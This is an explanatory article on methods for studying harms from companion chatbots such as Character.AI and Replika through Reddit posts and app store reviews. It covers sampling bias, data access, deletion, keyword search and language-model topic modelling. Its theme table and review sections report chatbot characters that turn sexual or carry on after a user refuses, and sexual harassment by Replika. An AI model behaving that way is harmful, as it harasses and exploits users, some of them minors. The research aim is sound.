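# User forums and app reviews as evidence of harm from deployed AI chatbots

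## What posts and reviews can show about a deployed chatbot

People publicly describe their experiences with AI chatbots on user forums and in app store reviews. Researchers collect these accounts to study harms that appear once a chatbot is in use, such as manipulation, sexual harassment and dependence. Dependence means use that a person finds hard to stop and that harms their sleep, work, relationships or wellbeing. The posts or reviews a study analyses are its corpus.

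One common kind of post comes from a teenager who talks to fictional characters on Character.AI. In one example, the writer spends all their time at home on the site, as well as breaks and lunch at school, has skipped classes to use it, and asks other users how to stop. This is a paraphrase of one of 318 posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17, which Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*. Unless the writer made it up, the post shows that use this heavy does happen. It doesn't show whether one teenager in ten has the same trouble or one in ten thousand, or whether the number is rising. It also doesn't show whether the chatbot led to the missed classes or the writer was already avoiding school.

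### The products and the places where people discuss them

A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts it with a general assistant, which people stop using once it has answered their question. Replika, which launched in 2017, gives each user a companion to name and customise. Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to those made by other people, including versions of celebrities and film heroes. Some people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions.

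Reddit is a forum site made up of topic communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and moderators and a name that begins with "r/". Members write under pseudonyms, which makes it easier to discuss things they would hide from people they know. r/CharacterAI had over 2.5 million members when Namvarpour and colleagues studied it. A Reddit post has room for a story, and other members can ask the writer what happened next. App store reviews are usually shorter, with a star rating and sometimes a few sentences.

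Developers test chatbots before release, but test conversations are usually short and some harms take months to develop. Teenagers in the Character.AI posts described casual or joking use that grew into something they could not control. One had thought of a character as a girlfriend for months. Other harms depend on events that happen only after release. In 22 of the 318 posts, the writers were upset about updates or restrictions, some of which had removed characters they had grown close to. A short test cannot reproduce the loss of an attachment formed over months. Anyone can create a chatbot on Character.AI, as the Australian online safety regulator eSafety points out, so the company cannot test every character in advance.

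In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) examined 119 articles and observed that much of the severe harm on record, including harm related to suicide and delusions, came from everyday use of general-purpose chatbots with no clinician involved. Earlier reviews had focused on chatbots that researchers supplied as health tools, often under study conditions.

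### Five kinds of claim

Researchers may use posts to argue that a harm exists, describe how it unfolds, estimate how common it is, assess whether it is growing, or explain what caused it. These claims need different evidence, and a study that supports one convincingly may provide no evidence for another.

One truthful account is enough to show that a harm exists, but researchers have to rule out jokes, inventions and misreadings. This is harder on a forum about role-play, where a dramatic passage may come from somebody's story. Screenshots help, and so do reports of the same unusual details from separate writers.

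An account of how a harm unfolds needs to give events in order, from why the person started, through what changed and how they were harmed, to what happened when they tried to stop. Forum posts often do this well because people in difficulty tell their story from the beginning. Fifteen of the teenagers' posts described quitting for a while and then going back. Researchers can keep reading until further posts add no new steps. But the posts rely on memory, and someone who now sees their use as a problem may describe an innocent start as if it had been part of the problem. Of the 291 accounts behind the 318 posts, 268 contributed a single post, so the pattern did not come from a few prolific writers, but the corpus shows nearly every writer at only one moment.

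The prevalence of a harm is the share of a defined population that has it. Estimating it requires a count of people with the harm, a count of the population, and a sample in which each member had a known chance of appearing, and posts provide none of these. Namvarpour and colleagues found that 60 of the 318 posts (18.9%) expressed frustration at the writer's own use. But they had found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", so the figure applies to people who were already writing about heavy use.

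*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, Character.AI holds data from 2.1 million accounts of American minors. Dividing the 291 posting accounts by that number gives about one in 7,200. Like the "one in five" from the same corpus, this figure does not show how common such struggles are among teenage users of Character.AI. People choose whether to post, many who struggle never post, and the posters may live anywhere in the world.

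Showing that a harm is growing requires measuring it the same way at several dates and knowing the number of users or active members at each. If posts about dependence double while the subreddit also doubles in size, the rate has not changed. News coverage or a change in what moderators allow can also raise the count.

Causal claims are the hardest to support, because they require a comparison with what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. A randomised trial approximates this comparison by randomly assigning who uses the product. A post gives the writer's own explanation, which may well be right but is hard to check. One teenager wrote that occasional use became daily use as they sank into depression. The depression may have led them to use the chatbot more, the heavier use may have made the depression worse, or both. Another, who had left school at 15 and saw no reason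 to keep going, wrote that everything changed after they found Character.AI. Researchers who accept writers' accounts of what harmed them must also accept accounts of benefit like this one.

Many findings from forums are best treated as signals, meaning patterns in reports that justify investigation but do not by themselves establish a cause or a rate.

### Harmful behaviour and harm

Harmful behaviour is something the chatbot says or does that could hurt a user, while harm is what the user suffers. Either can occur without the other. If a chatbot encourages self-harm and the user laughs and closes the app, the chatbot behaved harmfully but the user may not have been harmed. A teenager who loses sleep for weeks over an adventure story with a chatbot has been harmed even if every message is innocuous, and a reviewer who read the whole conversation might find nothing to object to.

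Diel and colleagues make a similar distinction. They divide harm to users into three groups (psychiatric, relational and cognitive) and put chatbot safety failures, such as false information or a poor response to a crisis, in a separate group. The distinction is hard to apply in practice. When they sorted the conceptual articles in their review, they put "inappropriate or harmful content" under both direct psychiatric harms and safety failures.

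A screenshot can document what a chatbot wrote, although it may omit what the user typed beforehand. Harms such as lost sleep or a neglected friendship usually become known only if the user mentions them. Counting sexual messages in screenshots therefore measures the chatbot's behaviour, but estimating how many people those messages hurt requires further evidence.

### Measuring how well a study sorts posts

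All five kinds of claim depend on someone deciding which posts count. Researchers usually start by screening a large collection for posts relevant to their question, using keywords, a classifier (a program that assigns posts to categories) or both. Human readers then sort the remaining posts. Four measures describe how well this process works, and one small example can illustrate all four.

Suppose that two raters read the same 100 posts and each marks 20 as describing dependence. They agree on 90 posts.

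| | Rater B marks it | Rater B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A marks it | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Rater A does not | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high, but two people who marked 20 posts each at random would also agree on most of them. Both would mark a given post with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would pass over it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level:

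kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when relevant posts are rare. A rater who marked nothing would still agree with rater A on 80 posts out of 100, but chance agreement would also be 0.80, so kappa would be 0.

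Kappa treats the two raters as equals, and two raters who share a misunderstanding can score very well. The other measures need a reference that counts as correct. Take rater A as that reference and let rater B be a classifier:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly relevant: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of truly relevant posts that the classifier flags: also 15 of 20, or 75%.
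- Specificity is the share of irrelevant posts that it correctly leaves unflagged: 75 of 80, or about 94%.

Precision depends on how rare the relevant posts are. If the same classifier is run on 1,000 posts of which only 20 are relevant, and its recall and specificity don't change, it finds 15 of the relevant posts but also flags about 61 of the 980 irrelevant ones. Its precision drops from 75% to about 20%. Precision measured on a test set with many relevant posts can therefore be much higher than precision across a whole subreddit.

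Namvarpour and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to identify posts written by teenagers. On 100 posts, the model's labels agreed with the first author's with a kappa of 0.74. The model then flagged 497 of 5,535 posts, and the researchers kept 318 of those (about 64%) after checking by hand. That percentage is a rough estimate of the screening's precision. The hand check can't be used to estimate recall because it covered only posts that the model had flagged.

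### From app reviews to Reddit

In an early study of this kind, *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (2020), Ta, Griffith and colleagues looked for benefits in reviews of Replika on Google Play, the Android app store. They downloaded and read 4,434 reviews and kept the 1,854 that mentioned some form of social support. They then applied thematic analysis, which involves labeling passages with codes and grouping the codes into themes. Companionship appeared in 77.1% of these reviews and emotional support in 44.6%. One hundred reviews (5.4%) described negative experiences, in which the chatbot seemed unsettlingly human or sent repetitive or nonsensical messages.

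The 5.4% figure is not a rate of harm among Replika users, because the researchers had already excluded 2,580 reviews that did not mention support, which probably included many of the complaints, and because an odd message is very different from dependence. Ta and colleagues acknowledged that they had no demographic data and did not know how long reviewers had used the app, that reviewers were self-selected, and that some reviews might be fake because developers gain from favourable ones.

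To make up for some of this, the researchers surveyed 66 Replika users recruited on sites including Facebook and Reddit. The negative theme did not appear in the survey answers. Instead, 23 of the 66 said that Replika had had no impact on them or that they were unsure whether it had. The researchers suggested several explanations, including the different question, improvements to the app, and the possibility that people with lukewarm opinions rarely write reviews. If the last explanation is right, any collection of reviews would leave out people whom the chatbot barely affected.

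Studies of Reddit became more common after 2022, when researchers published an analysis of dependence among Replika users there, and attention moved from support towards harm. Ta and colleagues found mostly support, but they had selected reviews that mentioned it. Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts that mentioned addiction or quitting, and found conflict, withdrawal and relapse. Selecting posts and reviews this way suits a study of how an experience unfolds, but comparing the two studies cannot show which experience is more typical, or that companion chatbots became more harmful between 2020 and 2026.

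### Where Replika and Character.AI stand

Both products have changed a good deal since researchers began to study them. The Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy in February 2023, citing risks to children. In May 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million after finding that Luka had no legal basis for processing users' data and no system for verifying their age (Reuters, *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million*, 2025). Replika is still running, and its *Privacy Policy* now describes an adults-only service that may check a user's age from a selfie or an identity document.

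Character.AI used to accept users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The limit took effect on 25 November. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026).

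In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer intends to keep the service running, and the company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

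Apple will give apps with romantic or sexual AI companion features a minimum age rating of 18+, and developers have until 12 January 2027 to declare these features, according to *Apple to Place Stricter Age Restrictions on Dating Apps* (Yildirim, 2026).

Namvarpour and colleagues collected posts from January 2023 to April 2025, when a 14-year-old could use Character.AI's open-ended chat within the rules. A 14-year-old who uses it now is evading the age limit, and so has a reason not to mention their age in public. Researchers who identify minors by stated age will probably miss many of them, so a drop in posts by self-identified minors after November 2025 would be weak evidence that fewer teenagers are dependent.

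## Choosing communities and collecting posts and reviews

Researchers first choose where to collect posts and reviews. A subreddit's purpose, rules and moderators affect which experiences its members write about.

### Which source suits which question

A product's main subreddit, such as r/CharacterAI or r/replika, usually has the widest mix of posts. Members share screenshots, report faults, complain about updates and sometimes describe trouble in their own lives, so it is a good place to learn what kinds of problem exist and how users react when the product changes. But unhappy users may leave the main subreddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) uses posts from 260 communities, including r/CharacterAICritics, r/CharacterAIrunaways and r/nomiai_exposed. A study that covers only the main subreddits would miss anyone who now posts only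 in communities like these.

Some communities, such as r/ReplikaLovers and r/ai_boyfriend, are for people in a committed relationship with a chatbot. Members can describe how an attachment grew over months and how an update affected it. They have less reason to write that such relationships are harmful, because that would criticise other members' partners as well as their own, and moderators may treat it as an attack. A lack of complaints in these communities is therefore weak evidence that members are doing well.

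Communities for people trying to quit have the opposite bias, because people who enjoy the product or gave it up easily have no reason to join. Members write about failed attempts to stop and how their use has harmed them, which makes these communities useful for studying how people stop and why they start again. The communities can also be very small. Of the 3,930 posts finally used from the 260-community collection, 2,254 came from r/CharacterAI and none came from r/aidependency or r/AIRoleplayAddicts, although the researchers kept only posts that seemed to come from teenagers.

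A general chatbot community such as r/ChatGPT includes people who would never join a companion forum, but most of its posts are unrelated to the topic under study. Kim, Parkhouse and Leung (2026), in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, ran the same keyword search on r/ChatGPT and on r/AskDocs, where people ask for medical advice. They kept 119 of 285 posts from r/AskDocs (42%) but only 172 of 1,537 from r/ChatGPT (11%). One of the r/ChatGPT posts came from a person who spent more than 12 hours a day talking to AI and paid less attention to sleep, meals and family. The researchers were studying health advice and found this account without looking for dependence.

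App store reviews come from people who may never visit a forum, including some who deleted the app after a day. They are useful for studying how a chatbot affects new users, but less useful for studying harms that take months to develop.

Researchers should save a copy of a community's rules when they collect its posts, because moderation can change a great deal. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, sampled posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Moderators had removed 14% of the posts from March 2018 and 78% of those from March 2022. If moderation of a chatbot subreddit tightened that much, complaints could disappear from view even if users had as many problems as before.

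### Getting data from Reddit

Reddit's API, the interface through which software can request posts, comments and votes, works poorly for historical research. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, a platform transparency assessment by a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reports that in its tests the same search term returned different numbers of posts depending on how the results were sorted, and that searches could not be limited by date. *PETLP* (2025) describes a June 2023 test on 18 current affairs subreddits in which posts more than about six months old were hard to retrieve.

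Many researchers used Pushshift, an independent archive that had been copying Reddit since 2015. According to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), it offered a search service and monthly download files that went back to Reddit's beginnings.

Reddit ended this arrangement in 2023. On 18 April it announced new restrictions and a paid tier for its interface, and on 1 May it banned Pushshift, according to a timeline by Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would still get free access, but this did not replace a searchable archive of the whole site. *Using Natural Language Processing to Describe the Use of an Online Community*, a study of posts about abortion using data from 2021 and 2022, describes its collection method as obsolete since the change.

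Academics can now apply to a programme called Reddit for Researchers. At a conference in October 2025, the researcher Ari Stillman said that the promised programme had failed to materialise (Snurb, 2025, *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*). But OpenMined, Reddit's partner in the programme, says in *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* that the programme has dozens of researchers. Kim and colleagues got their data through the programme in May 2026. They submitted an abstract with a plan for using the data, Reddit's research team reviewed it, and the two sides signed an agreement. Reddit then gave them credentials to query the data through Google BigQuery, an online database service.

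The ordinary interface also requires approval. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes access as case by case. Since November 2025, anyone starting a new project has had to apply for credentials. European law gives approved researchers a way to get data from the largest platforms, but House Science Committee Democrats (2024) noted in a letter about researcher access that Reddit was not on the list of covered platforms in August 2024.

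Two independent archives have taken over much of Pushshift's role. PullPush, which Namvarpour and colleagues used for their study of teenagers on r/CharacterAI, can search all subreddits at once. Arctic Shift offers large download files, a limited interface and a web tool that searches one subreddit at a time. Both can have gaps that a user won't notice. When PullPush came back online in October 2025, it had no posts later than 20 May of that year. A count of complaints from that copy would fall to zero after that date even if people kept complaining on Reddit. The download files can be incomplete too. The file used for *OP Reddit Post*, a dataset of Reddit posts, was described as covering the top 40,000 subreddits, but it stopped at the end of 2023 and lacked nine of the communities the dataset needed.

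Collecting posts without Reddit's approval also carries a legal risk, which two lawsuits may help define. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude, for scraping (copying pages with automated programs). Reddit alleges breach of its user agreement and related wrongs under California law, not copyright infringement. In March 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court. She wrote in her order that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but the order decides only which court will hear the case, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*.

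The second suit accuses the scraping company SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticised the suit as a threat to public access, but a judge allowed most of it to proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The defendants in both cases are companies, but a claim about how someone gained access could also apply to a university, so researchers should get advice before scraping and should not assume that public posts are free to copy.

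### Missing and deleted posts

Reddit numbers its posts and comments in sequence, so a gap in the numbers suggests a missing item. Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, used these gaps to check an archive that Jason Baumgartner of Pushshift had released and many researchers had treated as complete. Up to February 2016, the gaps amounted to at most 0.65% of posts and 0.043% of comments. By June 2017, they had grown to about 28 million posts and 36 million comments. Some of these numbers may never have been assigned to public posts or comments, but when Baumgartner tried again to collect 864,598 of the missing posts, he found 405,911.

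The gaps in the Pushshift data were clustered in time, which matters more for some studies than for others. Gaffney and Matias rated the risk highest for research that follows individual users, since one missing post can hide when someone quit or came back. They rated it moderate for counts, where small communities and rare events are most exposed, and minimal for training a classifier. *Examining the Popularity, Content, and Intersections*, a study of the cannabis-quitting community r/leaves, had no Pushshift data for the whole of 2013.

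Deletion removes far more than these gaps do. In August 2022 Reagle checked what had happened to posts from the previous March:

| Subreddits | Deleted by the writer | Removed by moderators or Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (15 communities) | 20% | 38% |
| Mental health, addiction and similar (14) | 32% | 16% |
| r/Advice | 47% | 43% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 43% | 78% |
| r/relationship_advice | 54% | 48% |

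Some posts count as both deleted and removed, because a writer can delete a post that moderators have already removed. Most deletions happened within a day or a week of posting. Reagle also interviewed 30 people about why they had deleted posts. Some said they had solved their problem or had received hostile replies, and others didn't want people who knew them to see the post.

Posts deleted for these reasons are not a random sample, so deletion can change a study's results as well as its sample size. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts (20%) describe serious dependence. If users delete half of those posts but only a fifth of the other 800, 100 and 640 remain, and the share describing serious dependence falls to 13.5%.

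Whether a study includes deleted posts depends on when they were copied. Pushshift often copied a post within a day, so it kept many that the writers later deleted. A researcher who requests the same posts from Reddit six months later gets only those that remain. Two careful studies of posts from the same subreddit and month can therefore have quite different corpora. Keeping deleted posts also raises ethical problems, especially when the writers are minors. The archives accept removal requests, but Pushshift's backlog was at one point more than a year long.

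Archives are also incomplete. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) took its comments from Arctic Shift, and about a fifth of them (86,937) had no text. Moderators or Reddit had removed 72,148, and the writers had deleted 14,789. In a study of harm, the missing text could include the posts that moderators found most disturbing.

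A keyword search finds only a small share of removed or deleted posts, because their text is gone and only the title can match. Of the 6,133 posts that Namvarpour and colleagues found on r/CharacterAI, only 170 were labeled "removed" or "deleted".

### Collecting app store reviews

An app store review comes with a star rating, a date, and often the app version, which helps connect a run of complaints to a particular update. Stores separate reviews by country, so a collection from the American store leaves out reviews from other countries. Researchers usually collect reviews with scripts that page through what a store displays, and the scripts may miss some. A reviewer can also rewrite an old review, which replaces the original.

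Short reviews often leave out the context. In their Replika study, Ta and colleagues noticed that people who complained of strange messages often gave no example and didn't say what the conversation was about. A reader can't tell from such a review whether the message was a harmless glitch or a sexual remark. Filtering by length can make this worse. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Replika reviews for *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* but dropped 51,730 that were very short or longer than 68 tokens (words or parts of words). The long reviews probably had the most detail.

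Developers influence who writes a review, because they can choose when the app asks for one. A request after a long, friendly conversation will reach people who are enjoying the app, but not those who deleted it in disgust. Some developers also offer rewards for reviews or pay for fake ones, and competitors can pay for fake complaints.

Fake praise lowers the share of reviews that contain complaints without removing the complaints. If 100 of 2,000 genuine reviews describe harassment, adding 2,000 paid reviews that praise the app cuts the share from 5% to 2.5%. Researchers can still study what kinds of harassment users report when there is a good deal of fake praise, but they can't reliably compare two apps by their share of complaints, because one developer may have bought more reviews than the other. Many similar reviews within a few days, with no detail about the app, are suspicious, although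 a request for reviews inside the app can also produce a burst of short, vague praise from real users.

### Building a keyword list

A large subreddit has too many posts to read, so most studies begin with a keyword search. Namvarpour and colleagues started with "addict\*", "dependant", "dependent", "obsess\*", "attach\*" and "rely\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. They read some of the results to check whether they were relevant, and noted other words that kept appearing. They then added "quit", "social life", "craving", "unhealthy", "escaping" and "I can't live without". They searched for "addict" because teenagers use it, though they avoid the word in their own analysis.

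The spelling of search terms affects which posts are found. Taken literally, "rely\*" matches "relying" but not "relied" or "reliance", and "dependent" doesn't match "I depend on him". "Attach\*" also matches posts that mention an attached screenshot. In the health study by Kim and colleagues, "GPT" matched SGPT, the name of a blood test. Reading a few dozen results for each word will reveal most false matches, but not the posts that the list misses.

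Missed posts are the larger problem because they never reach the corpus, so nobody reads them. *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* describes a search for people who state that they have been diagnosed with depression. The search patterns were precise, but they missed, for example, a writer who described life with depression and added "I'm diagnosed" in brackets at the end.

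Researchers can estimate how many relevant posts a keyword search missed by reading a random sample of the posts it did not match. Suppose a subreddit has 100,000 posts. The keywords match 2,000 posts, of which 1,000 turn out to be relevant. The researchers then read 500 of the 98,000 unmatched posts and find that 5, or 1%, are relevant. That suggests the search missed about 980 relevant posts, so its recall is about 51% (1,000 of 1,980 relevant posts). The estimate is rough because it rests on only 5 posts, and the true recall could plausibly be between 31% and 76%.

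The choice of keywords also determines which kinds of experience the study will capture. A person who writes "addicted" has already concluded that their use is a problem, and probably wants to stop. A teenager who writes "I was up with him until four again and slept through my exam" may be in just as much trouble, but that sentence contains none of the words on the r/CharacterAI list. The corpus will therefore overrepresent people who see themselves as addicted, compared with people who are losing sleep but don't think of it as addiction.

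Keyword searches also risk circular reasoning. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed the posts they collected with a model of behavioural addiction that includes withdrawal and relapse. A search for "craving" and "quit" is likely to return posts about both, so finding them in the corpus is unsurprising.

One remedy is to add search terms for the consequences of heavy use. For the 260-community collection, Namvarpour and colleagues included phrases such as "no sleep" and "skipped school". Another remedy is to add terms for benefit and ordinary use, or to read a random sample of all posts, so that researchers can compare the addiction posts with others. Wider lists bring in more irrelevant posts, which researchers then have to sort.

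### What to record

Other researchers can repeat a collection only if they know exactly how it was done. *The Use of Natural Language Processing Methods in Reddit*, a review of studies on opioid use, found that many papers say they analysed "posts" without making clear whether they mean opening posts, comments or both. Some also leave out the subreddits or the period. A full record would include:

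- the communities, why the researchers chose them and which others they considered, with a copy of the rules
- the source of the data, the dates that the posts cover and the date of collection
- the exact query, including wildcards, capital letters and whether it searched titles, texts or comments
- the number of posts and of separate writers left after each step, with duplicates and deleted posts counted separately
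- for app reviews, the store, country, language, sort order, app versions and any limit on length.

Kim and colleagues come close to this. They published their query, their list of candidate subreddits, and the date they collected the posts, 18 May 2026. The posts were written between November 2024 and October 2025. But the query discarded deleted posts before anyone counted them, so readers can't tell how much of the original discussion is missing.

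Reporting counts at each step also lets readers find mistakes. Namvarpour and colleagues report that they removed 746 of their 6,133 posts and had 5,535 left, but 6,133 minus 746 is 5,387. The 746 is probably an error, because removing the 428 duplicates and 170 deleted posts that they list separately does leave 5,535.

Some researchers publish the identification numbers of the posts they collected instead of the texts, so that others can request the same posts from Reddit. Posts that their writers have since deleted will come back without their text, so the second corpus will be smaller than the first.

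## Screening and sorting posts with language models

After a keyword search, researchers can use language models to pick out the relevant posts and group them by subject. Namvarpour and colleagues used language models at most stages of their 260-community study. They wanted to know which topics come up when teenagers discuss their relationships with chatbots and possible overreliance on them.

| Stage | What remained | Share of posts kept |
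|---|---|---|
| Posts from 260 subreddits | 895,600 posts | |
| Keyword scoring | 9,884 posts | 1.1% |
| Age classifier | 6,511 posts | 66% |
| Removing duplicates, deleted texts and very short posts | 5,608 posts | 86% |
| Extracting quotations | 3,930 posts, with 17,053 quotations | 70% |

### Keyword scoring and the age classifier

The keyword list had 11 groups of terms, covering subjects such as emotional attachment, compulsive use, isolation and teenage slang. The researchers gave each post points for the number of different terms and groups it matched, and extra points for certain combinations, such as attachment with distress. They kept posts with at least six points, and posts with three to five if they contained an especially telling term.

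A points system can include common words such as "stop", "left" and "alone" without keeping every post that contains one. But long posts have more chances to match, so the system favours people who write at length, and a desperate post of only two sentences may not score enough points to be kept. The researchers designed the search for high recall but did not report an estimate of recall.

GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, then classified each of the 9,884 candidate posts by whether its writer was probably aged 13 to 17. The prompt listed stated ages, high school and parental control as strong clues. Homework, exams and classmates were moderate clues, and slang was too weak to count alone. Three moderate clues were enough, so a writer who never gave an age could be classified as a teenager for mentioning homework, a teacher and prom.

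The wording of such a prompt can greatly change how many posts a model flags. In their earlier study of r/CharacterAI, Namvarpour and colleagues told the same model to accept posts only with very high certainty, and it flagged 9% of the candidates, compared with 66% under the newer prompt. The two sets of candidates also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

### Checking quotations against their sources

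The researchers next asked GPT-4o mini to copy out passages from each post, each covering a separate idea, event or problem. Because language models sometimes paraphrase or tidy up text they are asked to copy, a program checked each quotation against the title and body of its source post and discarded any that did not match exactly, including punctuation.

Checking that each quotation appears word for word in the post takes little computation and rules out invented quotations. It doesn't show whether a quotation represents the post fairly. If someone writes "My mum thinks I can't stop, but I quit in a weekend", the quotation "I can't stop" would pass. The check also doesn't show what the model left out. A quotation fails if the model corrects a misspelled word while copying, so people who make many spelling mistakes could have more of their quotations rejected.

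The researchers prompted the model to prioritise dependence, distress, loneliness, school problems and other harms, so the quotations are probably more negative than the posts they came from. They set aside 1,678 of the 5,608 posts, in which the model found nothing usable.

### How the topic model works

The researchers sorted the 17,053 quotations using topic modelling, which groups texts by subject without a list of subjects prepared in advance. They used the program BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022), which treats topic modelling as a clustering task. It works in four steps.

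1. An embedding model turns each quotation into a list of 1,536 numbers. Quotations with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "I was up till four with him again" and "my sleep schedule is ruined" should end up close together even though they share no important words.
2. A method called UMAP shortens each list to five numbers while trying to keep every quotation near its closest neighbours. Clustering works poorly on very long lists, because most items are then about equally far from each other.
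3. A clustering method called HDBSCAN finds places where many quotations lie close together. The researchers set the minimum size of a cluster at 35 quotations. Those that lie in sparse areas stay outside every cluster, as outliers.
4. BERTopic picks words to describe each cluster, favouring those that are common in that cluster and rare in the others.

The last step uses a formula:

weight = uses in this topic × ln(1 + average words per topic / uses in all topics)

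Suppose topics average 1,000 words, and "sleep" and "chat" each appear 30 times in one of them. Across all topics, "sleep" appears 40 times and "chat" 400 times. "Sleep" has a weight of 30 × ln(26), or about 98, and "chat" has a weight of 30 × ln(3.5), or about 38, so "sleep" ranks higher in the topic's description. The words don't affect how the quotations are grouped, because the clustering is already finished.

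To choose settings for sorting posts into topics, Namvarpour and colleagues tried 32 combinations in a first search and 360 in a second. They scored each one, with penalties for leaving many outliers or putting too much into one topic, and read sample quotations to check whether the topics made sense. The combination they chose produced 62 topics. Two others scored slightly higher, and the ten combinations they list produced between 41 and 77 topics. The number of topics therefore depends on the researchers' choices as well as on what teenagers wrote.

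Chance also affects which topics a model finds. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) identifies UMAP and HDBSCAN as the sources of differences between runs of BERTopic. *TriTopic* (2026), which introduces a rival method, reports agreement of only about 0.72 between repeated runs of standard topic models, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Namvarpour and colleagues fixed the random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. This lets others reproduce the same topics, but it doesn't show whether those topics would appear with a different seed. Researchers can check this by repeating the analysis with, say, 20 seeds and reporting which topics recur.

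The topic model left 6,435 quotations (37.74%) as outliers, which Namvarpour and colleagues excluded from their interpretation. A share this large is not unusual for short, informal texts. The best setup in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (2025) left about 73% of tweets as outliers. In *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025), a study of Belgian Dutch accounts of daily life, 59% of texts were outliers at first, and assigning them to the nearest topic cut the share to under 8%. Reassignment makes a topic model look more complete, but it can fill topics with texts that fit them badly.

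If a topic must contain at least 35 quotations, a harm that appears in only 20 can't form its own topic. Those quotations end up among the outliers or in a larger topic about something else. Rare harms can be severe, so anyone looking for them should also read a sample of the outliers.

### The seven themes and their counts

Two of the researchers together reviewed the 62 topics and the outlier group, reading the descriptive words, sample quotations and original posts. Of these 63, they kept 53 as topics, removed eight and merged two into others. They did not label the topics separately, so there is no kappa measuring agreement between readers. They then sorted the 53 topics into seven themes.

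| Theme (shortened) | Posts | Quotations | What people described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always available support | 1,553 | 2,561 | Confiding in a chatbot that is there at any hour and seems not to judge |
| Adolescent vulnerability | 401 | 667 | Age checks, safeguards and minors' use of companions |
| Roleplay and identity | 664 | 929 | Approaching painful events through fiction, or becoming more like a character |
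| Gendered and sexual scripts | 801 | 1,083 | Characters that turn sexual or carry on after a refusal |
| Emotional dependence | 844 | 1,154 | Lost sleep, less contact with people, panic during an outage |
| Moral, social and academic costs | 1,730 | 3,068 | Guilt, stigma, trouble with schoolwork, loss of control |
| Dependence on the platform | 584 | 816 | Updates, subscriptions and lost chat histories |

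Some accounts describe experiences that a researcher might not think to search for. One person felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although they knew it was not real. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether something they remembered had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. The researchers paraphrased these accounts to protect the writers, so readers can't compare them with the originals.

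The counts are harder to interpret. The theme counts add up to 6,577, more than the 3,930 posts in the corpus, because a post can belong to several themes. One quotation is enough to place a post in a theme, but a post is left out if all its relevant quotations became outliers. The largest theme covers 1,730 posts, or 44% of the corpus, but this can't be read as the share of writers, let alone of teenage chatbot users, who were harmed by dependence. The theme includes topics labeled "AI use for writing and schoolwork" and "AI detection workarounds", so some of its posts seem to be about homework rather than a relationship with a chatbot.

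The screening also favoured posts about school at several points. The keywords included "affecting grades" and "skipped school". The classifier counted mentions of exams and teachers as signs of a teenage writer, and the extraction prompt prioritised school problems. The accounts of missed revision may well be true, but the size of the theme can't show that chatbots affect schoolwork more than other parts of teenagers' lives. Namvarpour and colleagues describe their results as a map of the corpus, not an estimate of prevalence.

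### Inferring age from text

An age classifier measures whether a post reads as if a teenager wrote it. The researchers had no way to verify the writers' actual ages, so they call the posts "teen relevant". A person who checks the classifier reads the same text and can be misled by the same things, such as a parent describing a daughter's habits, an adult remembering school, or a 16-year-old who claims to be 19.

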